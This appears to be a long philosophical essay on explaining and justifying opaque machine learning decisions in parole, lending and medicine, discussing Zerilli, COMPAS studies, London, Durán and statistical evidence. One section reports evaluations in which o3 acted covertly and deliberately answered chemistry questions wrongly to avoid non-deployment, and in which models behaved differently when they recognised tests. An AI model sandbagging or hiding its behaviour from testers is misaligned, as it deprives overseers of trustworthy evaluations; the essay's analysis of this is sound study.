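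One argument is that a brief explanation can be more useful than a complete one. A town council that bans tall buildings could scan its members' brains during the vote and publish the images. Reporting the two or three considerations that influenced the majority, such as the belief that the ban was necessary to protect the area's recreational facilities, would be far more useful. The scans would contain more information, but they would obscure what a resident needs to know to challenge the ban. Zerilli thinks the same is true of a network's weights.

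The other argument is about prediction. To judge whether an action was justified, people need to know which factors actually led to it. If the council says it acted to protect recreation, an observer should be able to predict that it would vote the same way again in the same circumstances. An explanation that predicts nothing may be invented, so Zerilli treats prediction as the test of whether the cited reasons are the real ones.

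An explanation also has to summarise the behaviour of the bank's network in terms that people can understand and weigh. Being able to predict the network's decisions is not enough, because an engineer could predict every output by running an exact copy of the network on each file and still have no idea why it rejects people.

Zerilli also concludes that an explanation may be highly idealised, misdescribing the states inside the network, as long as it reliably tracks what the network does. He therefore requires explanations to be neither faithful nor complete. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, defends a similar tolerance by pointing to science, where people understand the world partly through models that are strictly false, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods". But Páez also argues that a purely functional understanding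 of a model falls short of what explainable AI is supposed to provide.

### Beliefs in a parole network

A network has nothing that looks like a belief, so Zerilli has to say what would count as one. In the small parole network with 80 inputs, the facts about a prisoner are like the positions of the pieces on a chessboard. He treats them as beliefs about the current case. The network also has the equivalent of general beliefs, namely the patterns it picked up from past offenders, which are spread across its weights. He imagines, "very crudely", that they include three rules:

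- If the seriousness of the offence is above 8 and the prisoner's age is above 21, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the number of past episodes is above some limit, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner behaved well, the risk is low. Otherwise it is high.

One example is a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence was in category 7 on a scale of 1 to 10. His offence category is not above 8 and his age is not above 21, so he meets neither condition of the first rule and comes out as low-risk. He has no earlier offences to count against him under the second rule, and his good behaviour makes him low-risk under the third. Anyone with these rules can predict the network's output without knowing its weights.

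The prediction is easy because the rules agree. But a 30-year-old who committed a category 9 offence and then behaved well in prison would be high-risk under the first rule and low-risk under the third, and the list doesn't show which rule prevails. Zerilli acknowledges that rules extracted to explain one decision may fail for others and may even contradict the network's other "beliefs". An explanation for the 30-year-old would also have to include how the network weighs his offence against his conduct.

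The rules also show how an explanation can support criticism. The first rule can classify a young man who has committed a very serious offence as low-risk because of his age. Yet Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, note that younger people are more likely to reoffend. A criminologist could object to the rule immediately. Zerilli's own example is a tool that links high criminality with Hispanic heritage and with having a sibling convicted for union picketing. A prisoner who learned this would have enough to challenge the score in court.

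Zerilli finds desires harder to attribute to a network than beliefs. A chess program can be said to want to win, but a parole network merely reproduces the kind of response it was trained to give. Saying that it "wants" to assign a risk score comes close to saying that it wants to do what it does. Zerilli concedes that such desires are trivial beside the network's beliefs, but he thinks they still matter for prediction. Knowing a parole officer's beliefs about reoffending is not enough to predict his vote if he secretly stands to gain from a prisoner's release. Zerilli says people can safely assume that the network, by contrast, will act on its beliefs.

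### The wolf in the snow

Researchers already produce explanations of roughly this kind, though they seldom describe them in terms of beliefs. Some explain why a network labelled a tumour malignant by showing similar tumours from its training data, much as a doctor cites earlier cases. Others change one input at a time and measure how much the output changes. The result can suggest a general "belief", for instance that a certain feature of an image is strong evidence of a cat.

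Zerilli's favourite example comes from LIME, a method that approximates a complex model around a single case with a simpler one. LIME's creators trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. LIME marked the patches of snow as the basis for the output. In Zerilli's paraphrase, the classifier believed that snow indicates a wolf, saw snow, and concluded that the animal was a wolf. Snow is not a property of wolves, so this is a bad reason, and a person can reject it without knowing anything else about the network.

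The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped people. They showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's outputs, including one wolf without snow that it had called a husky and one husky in snow that it had called a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 said it might be using snow or the background. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

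This is good evidence that a very partial explanation can expose a bad reason. But the researchers had planted the flaw, it was the same in every picture, and all the students had taken a course in machine learning. In a second experiment, people recruited online who were not experts in machine learning compared two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The first scored 94 percent on the usual test by relying on clues such as authors' names, but only 57 percent on texts from other websites. The second scored 89 percent on the test and 69 percent on the websites. After seeing which words each classifier had used, most participants correctly picked the second. They knew enough about religion to recognise an irrelevant word, which is the kind of background knowledge that Zerilli's argument requires.

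### Two factors and COMPAS

Zerilli cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College to show that a short list of beliefs can predict the output of a real tool. The study examined COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, gave each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions covered seven facts, including sex, age and criminal history. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right.

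Individual participants were right about 62 percent of the time. When Dressel and Farid pooled the answers for each of the 1,000 defendants, accuracy rose to 67 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for COMPAS, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The difference was not statistically significant. A simple statistical model using the same seven facts scored 66.6 percent, as Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports, and a model using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

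Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and found similar accuracy: 64 percent for people, 65 percent for COMPAS and 68 percent for their own simple model. People did worse than the algorithms on three other sets of cases, especially when they weren't told whether their answers were right.

The company behind COMPAS, equivant, objected to Dressel and Farid's statement that COMPAS uses 137 pieces of information. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 serve to identify what help an offender needs. The company also suspected that the two-factor model looked accurate because Dressel and Farid had tested it on the data they had used to build it. Dressel and Farid replied, in an email quoted in Motherboard's *Bail Algorithms Are As Accurate As Random People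 Doing an Online Survey* (2018), that the number of inputs made no difference to their finding.

Part of the dispute over inputs comes from different ways of counting. COMPAS has separate scores for violent and general reoffending. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson 2026) lists five inputs for the violence score: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work or education. The last three summarize answers to a questionnaire. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker 2020) puts the number of items behind this score at up to 26 of the 137. Neither 137 nor six is therefore a good guide to how much information the score uses. The company still keeps the weights secret.

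Zerilli writes that COMPAS turned out to be "predictable" from age and previous convictions, but Dressel and Farid's study did not show this. It compared how accurately COMPAS and a model using those two factors predict reoffending, and two models can be equally accurate while classifying different defendants as likely to reoffend. If one is right 67 percent of the time and the other 65.2 percent, they could make the same prediction in as few as 32 percent of cases. The survey participants' predictions matched those of COMPAS for 69.2 percent of defendants, so using their answers to predict COMPAS's output would have given the wrong result for about three in ten.

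There is also reason to doubt that COMPAS scores depend mostly on age and convictions. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the score from public data and found that it depended heavily on age but not strongly on criminal history. Many defendants with long records had low scores, possibly because of errors in the data. The two-factor model may predict rearrest well without being a good explanation of why COMPAS gives someone a high score. Zerilli may well be right that a few rules can sometimes predict a complicated system, but the two-factor study is not evidence for it.

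Their reconstruction illustrates his argument better, because it shows how a prediction can test an explanation of a secret model. The company's guide for users presents the violence score as a weighted sum in which each year of age lowers the risk by a fixed amount. If that were so, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal record, would fall along a straight line when plotted against age. They fell along a curve, so Rudin and colleagues had found a fault in the short explanation without seeing the model. They replied "It is an equation!" when the company said the formula was an informal description for practitioners.

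### When Zerilli asks for more

Zerilli accepts that reasons are sometimes not enough, most clearly when an explanation doesn't predict outputs reliably. This can happen when many factors contribute about equally. Naming only three of forty such factors would give poor predictions, but listing them all would defeat the purpose of a short explanation.

He also expects deeper explanations from very simple systems, because he thinks a system must do something resembling deliberation before it makes sense to ask for its reasons. A formula that multiplies income by one number and debts by another hardly deliberates, so people can reasonably ask to see the whole formula, and they are able to read it. He adds that explaining such a system in terms of beliefs may already explain its workings in depth, so the exception makes little practical difference. He exempts trivial matters as well, since nobody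 who tosses a coin over something unimportant wants a full account of the coin's trajectory.

A more serious exception concerns correlations that nobody can interpret. Doctors could make sense of the link between asthma and recovery from pneumonia once they remembered how hospitals treat asthmatics. But if the bank's network lowered people's scores for applying on a Tuesday, the bank could know the network's exact reason and still be unable to tell whether it was sensible. Zerilli thinks it would be rash to dismiss such a finding only because it is counterintuitive, but he agrees that even a rich explanation of the system might not be enough to assess the decision.

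This exception could cover a great many cases. People use machine learning partly because it finds patterns they would miss, and the most valuable patterns may be the ones nobody can explain yet. The exception may be rare for a bank, because most of what predicts repayment is familiar, but it could be common for a hospital network that finds unknown signs of disease in scans.

Zerilli's last exception is malfunctions. Someone who has to prevent a failure, or repair a system after one, may need to know how its parts work. Zerilli treats this as a different goal from assessing a decision, but the two are hard to separate when a fault affects only some people. If a missing phone number sometimes makes the network classify an applicant as a fraudster, rejecting her on that basis is a malfunction, and an explanation based on how the network usually behaves will miss it. Unsuspected flaws therefore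 remain a danger, and Zerilli would have to answer that an explanation of her particular case would reveal the missing number.

### How accurately an explanation must predict

Zerilli asks that an explanation predict outputs "at a level of accuracy significantly better than chance". To make this more definite, he proposes that the explanation do no worse than those people give for their own decisions. But he admits it may be impossible to measure how well human reasons predict human choices, so the proposal provides no usable figure.

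Beating chance is also too easy in some settings. In one set of cases that Lin and colleagues used, only 11 percent of defendants were arrested again for a violent crime, and COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time. Predicting that no one would be arrested would have been about as accurate. The same problem arises with explanations of a network. If a network labels 89 prisoners in 100 as low-risk, the explanation "it labels everyone low-risk" correctly predicts 89 percent of its outputs, but it is wrong about the 11 prisoners who have reason to complain about the decision.

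An explanation given to a prisoner labelled high-risk should therefore be judged by whether the stated reasons predict the output for people like him and whether the output would change if the facts cited against him changed, rather than by its overall accuracy. An auditor can test this by altering his file and running the network again. This partly answers Rudin's complaint that a person can't tell whether she is among the 10 percent of cases that an explanation gets wrong, because the auditor can check the stated reasons in her case. But a few altered files won't show how the network treats every similar case.

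### Race and its proxies

Zerilli considers a model that does not use race but does use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in most data. He admits that an explanation citing race as the reason for a high score would be "in some measure misleading", but he calls it valuable as long as it predicts the scores, because it would reflect a real correlation partly caused by discrimination.

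This is hard to accept when an explanation is meant to let people assess a decision, because two explanations that predict the same scores might lead to different judgments. If a court believed a tool used race, it would ask whether that was lawful, and the obvious remedy would be to remove race from the inputs. If the tool actually used age and convictions instead, removing race would change nothing, and the court would have to decide whether those factors were fair grounds for detaining someone.

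COMPAS may be a real case of this kind, as Rudin suggested in her objection to ProPublica. The journalists' analysis assumed a particular relationship between age and the score. Rudin and colleagues instead estimated the relationship, which is curved, and subtracted it. They concluded that race need not influence the score except through age and past offences, though they can't confirm this without the company's formula. Their result changes what a critic would have to show, but it does not make the score fair.

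Zerilli could exclude the misleading explanation by requiring explanations to predict correctly what would happen if a cited factor changed and everything else stayed the same. An explanation that cites race implies that changing only race would change the score. If race is not among the model's inputs, that prediction is false, however well race predicts scores across the population. Zerilli's own account suggests this requirement, since he says that the cited factors must have been "operative" and approves of methods that vary one input while fixing the rest.

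An explanation that passes the stronger test, however, must be faithful about the factors it names, even if it omits everything else and simplifies how the network combines them. This contradicts Zerilli's suggestion that tracking the network's behaviour is enough, whatever happens inside it. Páez describes a middle position on which an explanation can contain some falsehoods and still provide understanding, as long as its central claims are true. An explanation of a risk score can round the numbers, but its claim about which factor counted against the prisoner is surely central, so it must be true.

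### What talk of beliefs adds

The bank could give the applicant a list: low income, 0.2; defaults, 0.3; stable job, minus 0.1. It could also tell her that the network believed people with recent defaults rarely repay. The second explanation doesn't obviously add anything to the first, except a misleading suggestion that the network thought about her.

Zerilli largely concedes the point. Near the end of his argument he writes that brevity and predictive accuracy are crucial, and that if explanations that don't mention beliefs have both, "so much the better for them". So whether he is entitled to the intentional stance matters less than it first appears. Explanations in terms of beliefs do have one advantage over a list of numbers: they state a generalisation someone can dispute. A reader can learn from "Snow: 0.6" only that snow mattered, whereas "snow indicates a wolf" is a false claim that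 the reader can challenge. But "if there is snow, the output is wolf" also states a generalisation open to dispute, without mentioning a mind.

Michels (2024) records a related worry in *Zerilli*, a set of seminar notes on the article. People interpret one another through beliefs and desires because of what humans are like, and AI systems are very different, so there is no general reason to expect the habit to help with them. Michels also suggests that the approach may work only for easy tasks with clear conditions of success. Zerilli can answer the first worry by pointing to predictions, since the intentional stance has to be tested case by case. The second is harder to answer. A system that distinguishes wolves from huskies can be checked against the correct labels, and a loan decision can eventually be checked against whether the borrower repays. There is no such check for a network that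 ranks welfare claims by how deserving they are, and it may be unclear which beliefs and goals would make sense of its outputs.

### Whether a system can have deceptive motives

People sometimes lie when they explain themselves. Zerilli says that machine learning systems "are not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations", so people can assume good faith. This still seems right for the parole network, which turns 80 facts into a score. Its builders trained it only to match recorded outcomes, so it has no other goal for which a false score would be useful.

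The premise no longer holds for machine learning in general. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in about 13 percent of tests, for instance by withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. In one test, the model found a document saying that models that did too well on chemistry questions would not be deployed, and it deliberately answered some of the questions wrongly. Further training reduced the overall rate to 0.4 percent, but the researchers warned that part of the improvement might come from the model recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often once researchers had suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test, which raises the same suspicion.

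On Zerilli's account, a system has a goal in the relevant sense if treating it as having that goal makes its behaviour easier to predict. He therefore cannot object that these models only imitate deceptive people and don't really want anything. Someone who assumed that o3 wanted to be put into use would have predicted its wrong answers to the chemistry questions better than someone who assumed that it wanted to answer them correctly.

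These findings therefore leave the intentional stance intact and even make talk of desires useful, but they undermine the assumption that the desires are trivial. Zerilli's article is about networks trained on labelled examples, and he could fairly say that he never meant to cover models that also learn by trial and error to pursue goals. But a welfare office that wants help with claimants' letters is likely to use a language model, and it would be in the position of someone dealing with the parole officer who has a secret interest in the result. Besides knowing what the model "believes" about a claim, the office would need evidence of what the model is trying to achieve, which it could not get simply by asking the model or reading its stated reasons. Ordinary tests of prediction may not provide that evidence either, if the model can tell when someone is testing it. Lindsey observed in 2026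 that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so written reasoning is also becoming less available as evidence. In such cases the office has to examine the model's workings, at least far enough to learn whether it behaves differently when it detects signs that nobody is checking.

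## The view that knowing how often the algorithm is right is enough

A bank or hospital could test a model's results instead of examining its workings or the beliefs attributed to it. On this view, people may rely on a model that has been right often enough in similar cases, even if nobody can say how it works. They need only statistical-level understanding, which is knowledge of how the model performs over many cases.

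### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London defended a version of this view in 2019 with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors were justified in prescribing both because they had evidence that the drugs helped.

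London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge needs a certain beam because they have detailed models of loads and materials. Theories of disease are much less secure, so the result of a clinical trial is often better supported than the theory meant to explain it. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped it early because these participants were developing cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group.

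Doctors' judgements can be opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say exactly what she is relying on. It is also hard to measure how often she is right, harder than it is for a model. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". If an opaque model misses fewer tumours than an interpretable one, choosing the interpretable one will harm patients.

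He thinks regulators should approve models for specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions, because one good test result does not justify every use of a model. He also thinks hospitals should compare each model with existing practice in trials that measure what happens to patients. In his interpretation, the network that rated asthmatics as unlikely to die of pneumonia was right about who would die under existing care, but nobody had validated it for deciding who needed care.

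London is right that predicting which pneumonia patients will die is a different task from deciding whom to admit. But a trial that let the network decide admissions would have revealed the difference only by sending asthmatics home, which would have put them at risk.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects that drugs are the wrong comparison because doctors make decisions about drugs, whereas an algorithm makes a decision or helps to make one. A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still explain that she prescribed it because it has helped patients with similar symptoms. She can, but her reason is itself a track record. A doctor who relied on an opaque model could also say that it had been right about similar patients, and Buijsman allows that people may value doctors more for their reliability than for their reasons. The more important difference is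 that a drug trial measures whether patients get better, while an accuracy test measures only whether predictions come true.

### What an accuracy of 78 percent justifies

Suppose a parole board is considering 1,000 prisoners, of whom 200 would reoffend if released. A tool flags 70 percent of those who would reoffend and clears 80 percent of those who would not.

| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend | Total |
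|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| Cleared | 60 | 640 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 780 prisoners, or 78 percent. Only 140 of the 300 prisoners it flags, or 47 percent, would reoffend. A board member might mistake the 78 percent for a flagged prisoner's chance of reoffending.

A board that assumed nobody would reoffend would be right slightly more often than the tool, 80 percent of the time. The tool is still informative, though its overall accuracy doesn't show this. A flag raises the probability of reoffending from 20 to 47 percent, and a clearance lowers it to about 9 percent.

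The 47 percent also depends on the prison. If p is the share of prisoners who would reoffend, s the share of these that the tool flags, and t the share of the others that it clears, then the proportion of flagged prisoners who would reoffend is

sp / (sp + (1 − t)(1 − p)).

The share of flagged prisoners who would reoffend is here 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.16), or about 47 percent. In a prison where only 5 percent would reoffend, the same tool would give 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.19), or about 16 percent. Its overall accuracy would rise slightly, to 79.5 percent, even though its flags would be much less reliable.

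Whether this record justifies relying on the tool depends on what the board does with a flag. If the board offers flagged prisoners job training, the 160 mistakes do little harm and the record is probably good enough. If it keeps all 300 in prison, it detains 160 people who would have committed no further crime in order to stop 140 who would have. By a simple tally of harms and benefits, detention is worthwhile only if stopping one reoffender matters at least 1.14 times as much as avoiding one needless detention, and the error rates cannot show whether it does.

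### Durán's indicators of reliability

A record also has to be a good guide to future cases. Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has developed a theory of when it is, called computational reliabilism. It adapts Alvin Goldman's 1979 proposal that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people with good eyesight are justified in believing that there is a tree in front of them even if they know nothing about optics. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the idea to medicine. If a reliable system calculates doses of chemotherapy, staff are justified in believing that a dose is right even though they cannot follow the calculation.

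They recognise a reliable system by four indicators:

- verification and validation, which compare its outputs with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is merely an artefact of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation tools alone can justify relying on a model's output. Such a tool may give an appealing account of what the model did, but a doctor then needs a reason to believe that account, and a second tool that explained the first would raise the same question. Buijsman replies that some explanations avoid this regress, such as a correct statement of the smallest change to the input that would reverse the output.

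Doctors can agree that an algorithm's result is reliable and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a model that predicts a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction and claim to be putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that reliability justifies trusting a result but is not enough to justify acting on it.

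Durán has since moved further away from relying on success rates. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) describes reliability as a propensity to give correct results across an appropriate range of cases, which is "not merely a matter of track record". He now groups the evidence for it into three kinds: technical performance, including accuracy and the handling of data; scientific practice, meaning how well the system incorporates established theories and expert knowledge; and social evidence, which covers whether the relevant communities accept the results after debate and attempts at replication.

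Durán's example of an algorithm that has a good record but is not reliable is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It was about 95 percent accurate on more than 1,850 identity photographs. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had not just memorised the pictures. Durán still considers the network unreliable because it has no connection to any accepted knowledge about crime.

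Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, have argued that the network probably detected smiles. The non-criminals' pictures came from the web, where people choose flattering photographs of themselves, and the criminals' pictures did not. A test on photographs taken under the same conditions could have exposed this, so someone who trusts track records could reply that this one was just bad. But to design that test, someone had to suspect the photographs, and the 95 percent figure gave no reason to suspect them.

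Durán's theory is more plausible than relying on error rates alone, but it also requires some understanding of how the system works, because someone must know which scientific concepts it incorporates and how its designers chose its settings. Nobody has to trace how it reached a particular output. Durán also admits that he has no complete answer to how people should weigh conflicting indicators, so a bank could not use his list to calculate whether its network passes.

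The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different problem, which is that a single outrageous error can destroy confidence in a system that is almost always right, even though it barely changes the error rate. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because a number in its guidance software was too large for the space allotted to it. The same software had worked on Ariane 4, which flew differently.

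Durán (2025) argues in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that when a system makes an error, people should run it again under similar conditions. If the error does not recur, it may have been bad luck. If it does, they should look for an indicator of reliability that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. His example is NarxCare, an American system that wrongly marked a woman as a drug misuser because prescriptions for her pets appeared under her name. The missing indicator was a check on whom the drugs were for. Adding that check is sensible, but the system's average performance did not show that it was needed. Someone had to find out what had gone into the woman's score to clear her name.

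### Robbins on which decisions need explaining

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks that the result of an algorithm may need an explanation but the process that produced it does not, so people who demand explainable algorithms are asking about the wrong thing. He expects his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but not if she suddenly starts dancing, and nobody concludes that children must be explainable in general. Likewise, an algorithm's output needs an explanation only if it can seriously affect someone.

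When the risk is low, he would judge an algorithm by its accuracy. One algorithm he cites analyzes emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected them 30 seconds faster on average than human operators did, and it was 93 percent accurate, compared with 73 percent for the operators. Another algorithm classifies moles from photographs. Doctors do not have to explain why a mole looks suspicious to them, and the only consequence of a positive result is a biopsy.

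These cases are riskier than they look. If the algorithm wrongly clears a melanoma, the patient could die. Robbins argues that the emergency-call algorithm cannot make things worse, because without it the operator would have missed the same heart attack, but he notes a colleague's worry that operators may stop listening for signs themselves. He also reports that the mole classifier does worse on dark skin. He treats this as a failure of performance, not of explanation, which seems right because separate error rates for each skin colour would reveal it.

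This argument does not help the bank. Robbins holds that a refused loan does need an explanation, and concludes that opaque models should not make such decisions. He adds that making the models explainable would be pointless. An explanation, he argues, is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that person could write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

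Buijsman replies that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to state the rules. Most of us can tell a good driver from a bad one, but nobody has managed to write down everything a good driver does. The loan case shows another gap in the argument. A loan officer may know that income and past defaults are acceptable grounds without knowing how much each should count. Machine learning is in large part a way to find such weights in past cases.

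### When the setting changes

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using to warn doctors of sepsis. Its developer had reported an AUC, the ranking measure used for the pneumonia models, of 0.76 to 0.83. In 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the AUC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. About one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis.

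Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, also performed poorly in new places. Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best judgement. This is weaker evidence than the Michigan study, because disagreement with local doctors does not prove that the system was wrong. A model's performance can also fall where it is already in use if people's behaviour changes. Before the pandemic, fraud-detection systems treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but in 2020 so many honest people started gardening that such purchases became a less reliable sign of fraud.

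London could fairly say that these failures support his approach, since he asks for testing on several populations and repeated checks afterward. Wong and colleagues found the sepsis model's weakness by counting its successes and failures, without having to explain how it worked. But hundreds of hospitals were already using the model by then, and the count could not show whether it would also fail at another hospital. Someone who knew which signs the model relied on could at least ask whether those signs meant the same thing in both places, just as someone who knew about the garden equipment could have predicted the trouble in 2020.

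### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

A model can also pass every accuracy test because the tests measure the wrong outcome. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented a case in *Science* in 2019. American health systems were using a commercial algorithm to select patients with complex needs for an extra-care programme. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost over the next year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

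The algorithm predicted costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost roughly 1,800 dollars a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients above that score from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. When they worked with the developer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, their measure of the bias fell by 84 percent.

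The researchers discovered this without having to understand the algorithm's inner workings. They needed to know what it predicted and to have separate data on how ill the patients were. Defenders of track records can accept this and insist on a record of how well the algorithm predicts the outcome that matters. That is harder for parole than for health care, because databases contain arrests and not the crimes people would have committed. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, two people who behave identically can end up with different arrest records, and a tool that predicts arrests perfectly will still be wrong about who is more dangerous.

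### Choosing the group

Even a record of the right outcome covers a particular group of people, and each person belongs to many groups. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 prisoners are under 25. The tool flags 150 of them, of whom 90 would reoffend. It also flags 150 of the 750 older prisoners, of whom 50 would reoffend. The totals are the same as before, 300 flags with 140 of them correct. A flagged man of 40 therefore belongs to the group of all flagged prisoners, of whom 47 percent would reoffend, and to the group of flagged older prisoners, of whom 33 percent would. If he also has a job waiting for him, the rate for people like him may be lower still. Adding more details eventually leaves him as the only member of his group, and no rate exists for that group.

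Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. This works reasonably well for prediction, but the result then depends on what somebody happened to record.

Breaking results down by group can also reveal unfairness that a single figure hides. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, notes that COMPAS misclassifies defendants of different races about equally often overall. But its mistakes disproportionately label Black defendants high-risk and white defendants low-risk. A defendant who knew only the overall rate would not know which mistake he was more likely to face.

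### The prison yard and the bus company

Better statistics could solve many of these problems, but some philosophers doubt that any statistic about a group can justify burdening one of its members. They often begin with a case the legal scholar Charles Nesson described in 1979. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard. One takes no part, and nobody knows which. A prisoner picked at random is 99 percent likely to be guilty, yet hardly anyone would convict him on that basis. Most people would convict him, though, on the word of an eyewitness who is right 95 percent of the time.

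Civil law has a similar puzzle. A bus injures a pedestrian at night, and the only evidence is that one company runs 80 percent of the buses on that road. A civil court normally needs to find only that the company was responsible more likely than not. If an 80 percent share were enough, though, the company would have to pay for every such accident, including the ones its rivals caused.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the statistics lack a suitable causal connection to what the accused did. An eyewitness names a prisoner because she saw him attack the guard. The figure of 99 in 100 has no such link to him in particular, so if a court convicted him on that figure and he was guilty, it would have been right by luck. A prediction cannot be caused by a crime that has not happened yet, but Thomson's account allows other causal links. An addiction might cause both a prisoner's past thefts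 and his future ones, so evidence of the addiction would be causally connected to what he is going to do.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher gave a different explanation in 2012. They ask whether the evidence is sensitive to the truth, meaning that it would probably have been different if the accused were innocent. Had the prisoner stayed out of the attack, the eyewitness would probably not have named him, but the proportion of attackers in the yard would still have pointed to his guilt. They think courts should care about this mainly because of incentives. If courts convicted everyone in the yard, a prisoner deciding whether to join an attack would gain nothing by staying out.

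This test gives mixed results for the parole tool. A score based on a man's sex and his age at first arrest will be the same whether or not he has decided to change his life, but a score that takes account of his conduct in prison, or of whether he completed drug treatment, may well be different. The board has to know which factors the tool uses to know how sensitive it is to such a decision, and the error rates do not contain that information.

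Jorgensen, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that statistics may not be deeply defective evidence. How much evidence people need before they treat something as true plausibly depends on what is at stake if they are wrong. Relying on statistics raises the stakes because it exposes every member of the group to a new risk, while relying on evidence that traces back to someone's own voluntary behaviour can lower them.

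The puzzle applies less clearly to loans, because a bank can refuse an applicant without believing that she will default. A guilty verdict asserts that someone did something, whereas a lender can treat an 80 percent risk as a reason not to lend while remaining undecided about what she would do. People take umbrellas without believing that it will rain. So even if she deserves a loan if she would repay, and facts about other borrowers do not justify believing that she would not, the bank does not need that belief to refuse her. She may still have been treated unfairly, but the prison yard example does not show that she was.

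### Burdening people for what others did

In criminal justice the problem is harder to avoid. Jorgensen sets aside biased data and inaccurate scores as faults in how people use algorithms. She argues that even a flawless risk score rests on the behaviour of others, because it measures how often people who resemble the defendant went on to be arrested. Many judges and philosophers think that acting on such a score violates a right to be treated as an individual.

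One of her examples is *United States v. Shonubi*. A court convicted Charles Shonubi of smuggling heroin on eight trips. For sentencing, the trial court first estimated the total quantity as eight times the amount he was carrying when caught. After the appeals court rejected that estimate, prosecutors offered statistics about other smugglers arrested at the same airport. In 1997 the appeals court rejected these too, because they concerned drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi.

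More detailed statistics would not answer the objection. A court could tailor a sentence to fifty facts about a man and still be judging him by what other people with those fifty features had done. Jorgensen does not conclude that all prediction is wrong, however. She interprets the right as a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law, so that the state may not impose extra costs on some people because others broke the law. On this account, predictive tools are permissible in principle if

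- people can find out which factors the tools use,
- those factors are under people's deliberate control, and
- any burdens that people cannot avoid are fairly distributed, or outweighed by benefits to the same individuals.

An offer of job training could meet these conditions, since the flagged prisoners are the ones who benefit, but longer detention because of a man's age at first arrest could not. Jorgensen thinks her conditions rule out the most common uses of algorithms in bail decisions and street crime but might permit tools against white-collar crime. According to Dancy's *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (2026), the factors that can raise a risk score include parental neglect, experience of domestic violence and the criminality of relatives, none of which a person chooses.

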